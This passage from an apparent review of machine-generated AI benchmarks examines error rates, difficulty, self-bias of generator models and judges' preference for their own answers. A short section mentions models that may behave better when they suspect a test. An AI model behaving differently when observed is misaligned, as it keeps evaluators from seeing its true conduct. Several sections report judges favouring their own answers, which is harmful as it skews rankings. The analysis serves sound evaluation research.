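The best recent generators do at least as well. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) describes FLAME, which writes questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro builds a chain of reasoning in which each step applies something from the chapter, then writes a question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Two experts, one for each field, solved a random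 sample of the questions themselves.

A second test from 2026, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science Topics* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues), covers school science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, and a former science teacher on the team reviewed 240 of them.

| Test | Writer | Questions people checked | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | GPT-4o mini | 80 | 7.5% had a wrong key or no correct option |
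| YourBench | 26 models | 2,000 | About 15% were unclear, senseless or not answerable from the text |
| FLAME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 202 | 1.5% had a wrong key |
| School science | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 240 | No wrong answers; 1.7% missed the intended standard |

These rates aren't directly comparable. YourBench's annotators didn't have to decide whether the answer was correct, so its 15% is not a rate of wrong answer keys. The samples are also small, with 95% intervals of about 3% to 16% for BenchMaker and 0.3% to 4.3% for FLAME. All three of FLAME's errors were among its 100 machine-learning questions, and 3% on a sample that small is not clearly better than GSM8K's 5%. FLAME's overall error rate does compare well with the 6.5% that Islam and colleagues cite for MMLU.

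Writing questions from a document introduces its own errors. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports that Microsoft's phi-4 often made up irrelevant content, while OpenAI's o4-mini added facts from outside the passage. Those facts may be true, but a question that depends on them no longer tests what the document covers.

Expert-level questions are harder to write correctly, whoever writes them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 answers that had been marked wrong on three physics tests drawn from public sources. They blamed the question, the answer key or the marking program in 148 cases (97%), and the model in four. They also audited the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by human experts. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that part rose from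 47% to 79% and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 76%. The experts looked only at apparent failures, so the 97% is not the share of all physics questions that are faulty. Strong models answer most sound questions correctly, so faulty questions make up much of what they are marked wrong on.

Checking questions at this level takes far more effort than generating them. FLAME's 1,854 questions cost $515, or about 28 cents each, while its two experts spent 118 hours inspecting about 290 of them. Some projects therefore use models to do the checking. Four leading models rated 200 questions from *SPM-Bench* (2026), a generated test of PhD-level microscopy. Their average ratings ranged from 3.86 out of 5 for GPT-5.5 to 4.71 for Qwen 3.6 Max. *SPM-Bench* presents this as strong evidence of near-expert quality, but the averages differ by almost a point on the same questions, and all four models could miss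 the same scientific error.

### Finding the bad questions

Stanford AI Lab offers a method that uses answers many models have already given to help experts choose which questions to review. Models that do well on a test overall should usually do better on each question. If strong models miss a question that weaker ones get right, the question may be ambiguous or its key may be wrong. The method correlates each question's results with those of the other questions and with the total score, and flags questions whose correlations are unusually low or negative.

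A frontier model can then read each question, the answer key and several models' answers, decide whether the question is valid, and give a reason for an expert to check. The researchers applied the statistical method to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of those questions were flawed.

In a separate trial, OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions. About 30 were invalid, and 98% of the questions o1 flagged were in fact invalid. Nearly all the problems were in the marking rather than the questions. For example, a program accepted "4" but not "$4.00". Such errors can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest on GSM8K to second place after the corrections.

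The same tools should work on generated tests, but they will miss an error in the answer key if most strong models share the mistaken belief behind it, because the question's statistics will look normal. A model making the first pass may well share that belief too.

### Too easy, or too much alike

Models tend to write easy questions by default. FLAME's developers found that the easy and medium questions in early trials mostly asked for things such as definitions and barely separated the models, so they kept only the hard ones. Schroeder and colleagues counted a school-science question as trivial if at least 95% of the answers from nine models were correct. In 64 of the 72 combinations of subject area and question type, most questions were trivial. Their pipeline had already rejected 6,203 candidates for duplication, reading level and suitability, but those filters don't make the remaining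 questions harder. School science may be easy for current models, in which case better-written questions wouldn't be much harder.

Asking for harder questions doesn't work well either. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to write questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10, the levels correlated at just 0.021 with how often other models got the questions wrong. Asking it to rate the finished questions raised the correlation only to 0.089. BenchMaker instead measures difficulty by the model's own failed attempts, which raised the correlation to 0.415.

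A question can also look hard because its answer is wrong. In BenchMaker's maths test, adding the two steps that correct errors reduced the models' error rate on the hardest questions from 63% to 52%. The steps that increase difficulty then raised the error rate to 77%, slightly above the 75% for the hardest questions in the human-made test. But measured correctness fell again, which suggests that some of the regained difficulty came from new errors.

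Zheng, Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern among generators. The share of questions rejected by automatic checks ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next 80B. Models with more rejected questions also tended to write questions that separated strong from weak models less well (correlation −0.62). With only six generators, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that some tests seem hard only because their questions are faulty. Models' skill at answering questions was only loosely related to their skill at writing them (correlation 0.37).

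Variety is difficult to measure because questions can use different words and still test the same thing. In BenchMaker, random attributes made the vocabulary richer, but the questions were no more varied in which models got them wrong. YourBench's results suggest a trade-off between variety and quality. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but the lowest diversity score, 0.26 out of 1. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity, 0.93, with 81% valid. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since DeepSeek V3 had a diversity score of about 0.90 with about 90% valid.

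FLAME controls variety by writing questions for every textbook chapter. Islam and colleagues measure how evenly a test covers its topics with

*H* / log *K*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Here *K* is the number of topics and *p*ᵢ is the share of questions on topic *i*. The result is 1 if every topic has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions are on one topic. FLAME's machine-learning test scores 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the matching part of MMLU-Pro. The comparison favours FLAME, since the topics are the chapters its questions came from. A test can also cover its topics evenly and still lack some question formats. The teacher who reviewed the school-science test found no diagrams and no data to interpret in 240 questions, though some of the standards require both.

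### Scenarios that look like tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, as the Claude models may have done in Bloom. This matters a great deal in a test of behaviour, but little in an exam. Counting the models' remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they notice, because a model can notice without mentioning it.

BenchMaker, YourBench, FLAME and BenchBench deal with exam-style questions, and none of them measures this problem. Bloom's realism score is only one model's estimate of how convincing a scenario will be to another. The low error rates above therefore don't show that generated scenarios are realistic, because a scenario can be clear and varied but still obviously artificial.

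### Can a model write a question it cannot answer?

If a model writes a problem and then solves it to get the answer key, the problem is by definition one that the model can solve. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument and proposes that the generator instead start with a simple problem and its solution, then hide parts of the solution in a long text or leave them to be inferred. The generator already has the answer, but a model that sees only the finished problem has to find or infer those parts.

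Some evidence suggests that models can write questions that they later get wrong. In *Explain-Query-Test* (2025), Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explain concepts from the subjects in MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote multiple-choice questions from its own explanation, then answered them without seeing the explanation. The models generally did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, with the largest drops in subjects such as biology and psychology, where they normally do well.

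Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret this as a gap between explaining a concept and understanding it. But a model can also be marked wrong on its own question because the question is unclear or the key is wrong, and their method doesn't separate these cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always chose the same option when the question was reworded, so most of its misses were probably stable disagreements with its own key rather than slips. In their abstract, they also describe the correlation between scores on self-written questions and MMLU-Pro scores as strong, but the reported figure is 0.361, which is too weak to support using such questions as a substitute for an outside test.

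FLAME gives better evidence because experts checked its answer keys. The models that took its tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written and verified the questions. Even the best model got 28% wrong in machine learning, 32% in corporate finance and 50% in personal finance. Experts examined 88 questions that Gemini or Claude had missed and found only two wrong keys. A model given a textbook and a worked chain of reasoning can therefore write sound questions that it can't reliably answer without those aids.

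A model's ability to check answers still limits how hard its questions can be, but that limit may be rising quickly. In *UQ* (2025), a study of how to assess answers to unsolved questions, OpenAI's models from o3-mini to o3 improved faster at judging other models' answers to hard questions than at answering them. *CoDiQ* (2026), which describes a generator of difficult reasoning problems, explains that requiring a valid solution for every problem caps the difficulty, because it may exclude problems that have a solution the model can't produce. Dropping the requirement would allow those problems, but they are of little use in a test unless someone can establish the right answers.

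## Does a model score higher on a test it wrote?

The two models that wrote and checked FLAME's questions missed many of them, but they might have done even worse on questions from another source. *Generator self-bias* is the advantage a model has on a test because it wrote the questions or the reference answers. Two studies from 2025 found that models usually do better on their own tests than other evidence about their ability would predict. The advantage varies widely with the model, the kind of answer and the language of the test.

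### Measuring the advantage

A high score on one's own test proves little, since the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, a study by the team behind BenchMaker, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test. If *a*(*M*, *T*) is the accuracy of model *M* on test *T*, and there are *K* reference models, the relative performance of *M* is its accuracy divided by the group's average:

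*R*(*M*, *T*) = *a*(*M*, *T*) / [(1/*K*) Σₖ *a*(*M*ₖ, *T*)]

Self-bias is the difference between a model's relative performance on its own test and on a human-made test of the same subject:

*B*(*M*) = *R*(*M*, own test) − *R*(*M*, human-made test)

Suppose a model scores 72% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and 55% on the human-made test, where the group averages 50%. Its relative performance is 1.2 (72/60) on the first and 1.1 (55/50) on the second, so its self-bias is 0.1. On a test with an average score of 60%, a self-bias of 0.1 equals six percentage points.

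Seven models each used the BenchMaker method to write a maths test and a language-understanding test. All seven took every test and served as the reference group. The human-made tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Self-bias, maths | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 |
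| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008 | −0.006 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for more than half of the maths total, and the other six models average only 0.056.

The individual rows are less reliable than the averages because some models had probably seen the human-made questions in training. A statistical test found signs of this in maths for QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model, and in language understanding for those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are the models with the lowest self-bias in each subject. Having seen the human-made test raises a model's relative performance on it, which makes its self-bias look smaller. It also lowers the other models' relative performance on that test, which makes their self-bias look larger. Relative performance on any test must average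 1 across the seven models, so these errors cancel in the bottom row.

However, dividing by the group's average doesn't fully correct for difficulty. A weak model that scores 40% on a test where the group averages 50% has a relative performance of 0.8. On an easier test, it might score 85% against an average of 90%, which is 0.94, without any favouritism. If weak models tend to write easy tests, this effect accounts for part of the measured self-bias.

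### Credit for a repeated mistake

The hands of a clock overlap 22 times in 24 hours, but it is easy to think they overlap 24 times. A model that makes this mistake when writing a test will put 24 in the answer key. When it takes the test, it will probably answer 24 again and get the point, while a model that answers 22 will be marked wrong.

A few such questions can reverse a result. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 100 questions, 10 of them with a wrong answer key, and then takes the test alongside a rival model.

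| | Writer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 sound questions | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers to the 10 questions with a wrong key | 1 | 8 |
| Answers that repeat the key's mistake | 8 | 1 |
| Score with a correct key | 81 | 88 |
| Score with the writer's key | 88 | 81 |

The rival is really seven points better but finishes seven points behind.

Yuan and colleagues looked for three possible sources of self-bias. For each, they measured how far a model's relative performance rose above its level on the human-made test.

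- Wrong labels: the questions come from people, but the model writes the answer key.
- Question domain: the model writes the questions, perhaps on topics it is good at, and people reword and answer them.
- Language style: people write the questions and the key, and the model rewords the questions.

The second experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini to reword and answer every model's questions because paying people to do it was impractical. If o3-mini shares mistakes or habits of phrasing with some of the tested models, the resulting figure for question domain will include the effect of those similarities.

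| Source | Maths | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, which in maths is 0.137, a third more than the self-bias of 0.103. The effects come from separate experiments and probably overlap, so the percentages are only approximate shares of the self-bias. Still, wrong labels have by far the largest share in both subjects, so they are very likely the main source.

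*Silencer* also includes a short proof that models agree with their own answer keys more than with each other's, on average. Let *pᵢ*(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model writes the key and later answers independently, the chance that the two match is Σ *pᵢ*(*y*)². If model *j* writes the key, the chance is Σ *pᵢ*(*y*)*pⱼ*(*y*). With *T* models, the average match when each uses its own key exceeds the average over all pairings of writer and test-taker by

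(1/2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_*y* [*pᵢ*(*y*) − *pⱼ*(*y*)]²,

which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. Suppose one model answers 24 to the clock question with probability 0.9 and 22 with probability 0.1, while another has the reverse habit. Each matches its own key 82% of the time and the other's key 18% of the time. The result holds only on average. A hesitant model can match a confident model's key more often than its own.

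The share of wrong answer keys also limits the effect. If 10% of the keys are wrong, repeated mistakes can add at most ten points to the writer's score and take at most ten from a rival's. In *Silencer*, o3-mini judged about 12% of the keys in the generated maths tests to be wrong, so the effect could be large there. At the 1.5% that experts found in FLAME, it could move the gap between two models by at most three points.

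An answer key written by a language model may favour a class of systems as well as the model that wrote it. In tests of search engines, the key is a list of which documents are relevant to each query. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that search systems built on language models score higher when a language model has made that list.

### Having several models write the test

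Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, uses several generators to correct one another.

1. *Shared attributes.* Each model lists the topics and other attributes it would use to vary the questions. Every model then sees all the lists and merges them into a better one, so that no test covers only its writer's favourite topics.
2. *Cross-paraphrasing.* A generator picked at random rewords each question without changing its meaning.
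3. *Label calibration.* All the generators answer the question and give their reasoning. The original writer reads the answers and decides whether to change the key.
4. *Weighted ensemble.* The program combines the tests and takes more questions from those that seem less biased.

The last step needs an estimate of bias, but no human-made test may exist to compare with. The program therefore uses the combined test as a stand-in. It starts with equal weights and works out every model's score on the combination. It then correlates the scores on each separate test with the combined scores, and sets the weights in proportion to those correlations:

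*wⱼ* ∝ max(0, corr(*sⱼ*, Σₖ *wₖsₖ*))

Here *sⱼ* is the list of all the models' scores on test *j*. The new weights change the combined scores, so the program repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. The method assumes that the tests are mostly right when they agree. If a generator wrote an unusually good test that therefore ranked the models differently from the other tests, that generator would get a lower weight.

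The table shows the effect of each addition on tests made with BenchMaker. "Agreement" is the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on the human-made ones.

| Version | Self-bias, maths | Agreement, maths | Self-bias, language | Agreement, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
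| Tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| Tests combined with weights | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

The top row differs from the earlier averages because this experiment used a pool of 16 reference models and averaged over many random selections. Yuan and colleagues also tried common-sense reasoning and a simpler method of writing questions. Across all six combinations, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and they report that the correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

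Most of the reduction in self-bias comes from combining the tests, because a model that wrote a third of the questions has an advantage on only that third. Equal shares left a self-bias of 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. With three generators, the weights made almost no difference (0.030 against 0.031 for equal shares). Writing more questions didn't help either. Self-bias in the equal mixture stayed at about 0.021 when the team went from 50 to 200 questions per topic, because a larger sample doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

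Label calibration alone lowered self-bias in maths only from 0.121 to 0.111, less than one would expect if wrong labels are the main cause of the bias. Paraphrasing lowered it slightly more, to 0.107. Calibration probably had little effect because it left most of the wrong labels in place. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the labels correct before calibration and 89.2% after.

The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. An evaluator could get most of the benefit with less work by having several models write equal shares of the test.

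### Changing the writer and testing again

Several benchmark teams have looked for self-bias more simply, by having a second model write another version of the test. They mostly found little.

*UniCode* (2025), a benchmark of coding problems, compared a set written by OpenAI's o4-mini with 104 problems written by DeepSeek-R1. Five models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.984. o4-mini led DeepSeek-R1 by 10.3 points on its own problems and by 8.6 on DeepSeek's, so neither model gained much from writing the test. With so few problems, though, an advantage of several points could easily have gone undetected.

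*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tests agents that use software tools and work with images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its scenarios, and GPT-5.4 wrote an alternative set from the same outlines. GPT-5.4 scored 0.39 on Gemini's scenarios and 0.31 on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also fell, from 0.35 to 0.26, so the drop isn't evidence that models do worse on their own tests. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude was 0.04 on Gemini's scenarios and 0.05 on its own. GPT-5.4's scenarios seem to have been harder for both models, or more often faulty, since they didn't go through the expert review or the check that every task could be solved.

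*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle clashes between social roles, includes a less informative check. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both GPT-4.1's scenarios and its own, and the paper concludes that a model gains no advantage from writing the scenarios. But coming first on both tests doesn't rule out an advantage, because a model can still lead by more on the test it wrote.

Other teams limit what the generator can influence. In *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movement in first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, while rules derive the right and wrong options from existing annotations of the video. Four models, including Gemini, also try to answer without seeing the video, and the team drops questions that Gemini and at least one other model get right. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*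 (2026) creates its test documents from templates, without a language model. It cites earlier research in which small models favoured data they had generated but larger ones didn't.

*AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to build its coding test, so that any bias would favour a single model family. The paper reports a suspected slight tilt towards DeepSeek, but one of the steps it examined, DeepSeek-R1's review of the problems, helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than DeepSeek-V3. Models from different developers increasingly learn from each other's output, which makes this kind of bias harder to measure.

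### When the writer also marks

*Silencer* uses multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, so it measures only the effect of writing the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies models that both write and mark tests, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in Bloom. It tests translation, which has no single correct answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, Bemba, Luo, Kurdish and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English. Each model then marked the translations of its own texts from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the marks for each text into ranks.

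If *r*(*M*, *P*) is the average rank of model *M* on the benchmark that model *P* wrote and marked, and there are *n* models, the bias of *M* is

bias(*M*) = *r*(*M*, *M*) − [1/(*n* − 1)] Σ_{*P* ≠ *M*} *r*(*M*, *P*).

Rank 1 is best, so a negative figure means that a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
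| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Claude's average rank is 1.123 on its own benchmark. On the other two, it is 1.564 and 1.782, for a mean of 1.673. Its bias is the difference, 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

Each model that wrote a benchmark ranked first on it. At most one of these rankings can be right about the best translator overall, so someone relying on a single benchmark would have had a good chance of choosing the wrong model. The bias varied by language, and in Kurdish Gemini's was practically zero (0.005).

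The measure exaggerates the size of the bias, because the other models favour themselves too. If three models translate equally well and there are no ties, each should get an average rank of 2. But if each one ranks itself first and orders the other two at random, it gets rank 1 from itself and an average of 2.5 from the others. The formula then gives −1.5, although the model has moved itself up only one place. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard.

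To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of marking it, the team repeated the comparison with MetricX-QE, a specialised program that scores translations, as the judge. To test for judge self-preference, they also had the three models mark translations of texts that people had written.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
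| Wrote the texts and marked | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Marked, with texts by people | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

All three models showed a bias when they wrote the test but didn't mark it. When they also marked it, the bias grew slightly for GPT-4.1, doubled for Gemini and became nearly six times as large for Claude.

The experiment shows that a model which has written a test gains more if it also marks the answers. Xu and colleagues go further, concluding that the two biases add up and that the combination is always worse than either alone, but the bottom row doesn't support this. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, marking human texts produced a larger bias than writing and marking together. According to an appendix, the bottom row isn't directly comparable because the texts were different. If so, the experiment can't show that the biases add up either.

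### Repetitive texts

The team attributes the writing bias to each model's own "dialect", which that model handles better than others do. The instructions specified a topic, subtopic, length and style for each text to make the texts varied. But each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. The team measured similarity with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against the closest matches among its own texts and about 32 against the closest matches from the other two models.

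Some texts broke down altogether. Four-word phrases kept repeating in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times. When Gemini translated the text, it replaced the repetition with an ordinary phrase about carrying out various other activities.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models gain an advantage by repairing their own broken texts in this way, but the evidence is thin. The paper's percentages imply that Gemini repaired 12 of its own 89 broken texts in translation, while GPT-4.1 repaired eight of them and Claude five. A difference of a few texts can't explain much of the bias.

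A second possible cause is that models avoid writing what they can't translate. The standard instructions asked for a text together with a reference translation. When the team asked for the text alone, translations of Gemini's Bemba texts had an average error score of 8.49, up from 2.73, which suggests that Gemini had been choosing easier material. The score for Claude's texts hardly changed. All three models were still biased without the reference translations, so this can't be the whole cause.

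The best evidence for the role of repetition comes from filtering each model's 200 texts. The team picked the 50 most similar to the rest, the 50 least similar and a random 50.

| Texts used | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote only: most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Wrote only: random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Wrote only: most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
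| Wrote and marked: most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Wrote and marked: random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Wrote and marked: most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Keeping only the most varied texts reduced every model's bias when an outside judge did the marking, and eliminated Claude's. This requires writing four times as many texts as the test needs. When the models also did the marking, the filter still reduced Gemini's bias, but Claude kept most of its bias and GPT-4.1's didn't change significantly, so better texts alone can't correct a judge's preference for its own translations.

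### English, Korean and everyday questions

Xu and colleagues chose four low- to medium-resource languages, for which little text is available and which the models know relatively poorly, because differences in scores are hard to see in languages the models know better. In a trial from Chinese into English, nearly every translation got close to full marks. Each model still gave itself the highest average, but by less than a tenth of a point.

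The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, ranging from −0.15 to 0.14 with no consistent sign. The three models' English texts were all varied, which fits the repetition explanation. But reversing the direction of translation also changes what the judge has to read, and the marking bias shrank in the same way on texts by people, which contain no model's dialect. Repetition therefore can't be the only reason the language matters.

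The team then moved from translation to open-ended questions like those people ask on Chatbot Arena. The three models again wrote the questions, answered them and marked the answers, without any human votes.

| Language of the questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

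GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 in all three languages, whereas Gemini and Claude fit Xu and colleagues' description of the bias in English and Korean as close to zero. An evaluator who works in English therefore still has to check the particular model. The result for Claude Opus 4 is mildly reassuring about Bloom, which used its successor, although rating an answer's quality is a different task from rating how sycophantic or self-protective it is.

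### Using a strong model to test weaker ones

Many evaluators want to compare models much weaker than the one writing the test. Xu and colleagues found that a frontier model remains usable for this. They had the same three frontier models write and mark Bemba benchmarks for three open models, which anyone can download. The figures are average ranks.

| Model tested | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
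|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.125 | 1.110 | 1.160 |
| Mistral Large | 1.675 | 1.623 | 1.630 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.335 | 2.558 | 2.285 |

All three benchmarks put the models in the same order with similar ranks, except that GPT-4.1's benchmark placed Qwen3 somewhat lower than the others did. Gemma comes from Google, like Gemini, but Gemini's benchmark ranked it no higher than the other two did. The agreement isn't surprising, because the models that wrote the benchmarks weren't being tested and the open models were far enough apart that small biases didn't matter. Comparing two weak models of nearly equal quality would be a harder test. The open models could hardly have written the benchmarks themselves, because the texts they wrote in these languages in early trials weren't good enough.

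## How can favouritism be told apart from better answers?

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be right, because the models that judge best also tend to write the best answers. Suppose a model compares its answers to 100 questions with a weaker model's and picks its own 85 times. If its answers were better on 83 of the questions, it has hardly favoured itself. If they were better on only 60, it has given itself about 25 wins too many. The count of 85 is therefore little evidence of favouritism without a separate measure of which answers were better.

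Many early tests of self-preference had no measure that could tell favouritism apart from better answers. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 each use a different one: answers that a program can check, the verdicts of other models, the judge's own votes on other models' failures, and other judges' votes on the same answers. Their methods apply to current frontier models, but their effect sizes may not, because the studies mostly tested open models from 2024.

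### Questions with a checkable answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) used competition maths problems (MATH-500), exam questions (MMLU) and coding tasks (MBPP+), whose answers can be checked objectively. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, ranging from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and saw every pair in both orders.

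The informative questions are those that exactly one of the two models got right. On these, the team calculated two figures for each judge:

- *Legitimate share*: of the judge's votes for itself, the share in which its answer was the right one.
- *Harmful rate*: of the cases in which its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, the share in which it voted for itself anyway.

Stronger models chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 between ability and self-preference on the three benchmarks. They were also more accurate judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), so much of this preference was deserved. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer on MATH-500, it was right 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, it did so 73% of the time.

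The 97% and 86% figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose only one of two models gets each of 100 questions right, with the judge right on 95 and its rival on five. If the judge votes for itself on 93 of the 95 and on four of the five, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct (93 of 97), yet it votes for itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong. This has little effect on the result against a weak rival, but would badly distort it against a rival of equal ability, because the judge would be wrong on half of these questions.

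Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues compare the 86% with the model's overall rate of voting for itself, 55%. This comparison exaggerates the problem because the overall rate includes questions that both models got right or both got wrong, where a tie is often the sensible verdict.

The harmful rate also doesn't show why the judge prefers its own wrong answers. A model that wrongly thinks a clock's hands overlap 24 times a day will probably vote for "24" whoever wrote it. That vote comes from an error of knowledge, and it would count as self-preference here only because the judge had given the same wrong answer itself.

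### Other models' verdicts as the standard

Most tests that need a model as judge have no checkable answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues therefore measure quality by the combined verdict of three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They call this verdict a "gold judgment", although no person or program has confirmed it.

Let *δ* be how much better the judge's answer is than its rival's, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own answer. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is then σ(*δ* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(*δ*). The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the average of

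σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*).

In practice, it is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judgment gives them.

Subtracting the gold judgment's win rate from the one a model gives itself can change the conclusion about whether the model favours its own answers. On open-ended requests from a set called AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while the gold judgment gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which suggests that it slightly undervalued its own answers. Comparing its 52.3% with the 50.0% it received when Llama was the judge would have suggested that it slightly favoured itself.

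A difference this small could be chance. The team used 500 requests, and if the judge and the gold judgment disagree on a quarter of them, the standard error of a DBG score is about 2.2 points. The gold judgment also has errors. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the larger model's win rate was 63% according to people and 66% according to the gold judgment, but the two agreed on only 74 of the 100 verdicts (a kappa of about 0.43). Three model judges can also share a mistaken preference, which would make a judge without it look biased.

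The DBG score is also hard to compare between judges, because the same bias moves a close contest more than a lopsided one. With *b* = 0.5, a model whose answers deserve to win half the time picks them 62% of the time, a DBG score of 12 points. If its answers deserve to win 90% of the time, it picks them 93.7% of the time, a score of less than 4 points.

*Beyond the Surface* also includes a small test of commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. On the remaining pairs, it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% in the gold judgment. However, these pairs probably had the clearest winners, so the gold judgment might also have favoured Claude on more than 88% of them.

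When judges give scores instead of choosing between two answers, one judge may also be consistently more lenient than another, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out. A lenient judge would then seem to favour itself even if it was just as lenient to every other model. Pairwise judging avoids this, because the judge can't raise one answer's win rate without lowering the other's.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that larger models had less self-preference, and they recommend that evaluators use larger models as judges. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the very small Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. The advice is probably good, but these figures don't show that small models favour themselves. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it gives itself a win rate of 50%, which produces a DBG score of 42 points without any favouritism.

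### The judge's votes on other models' failures

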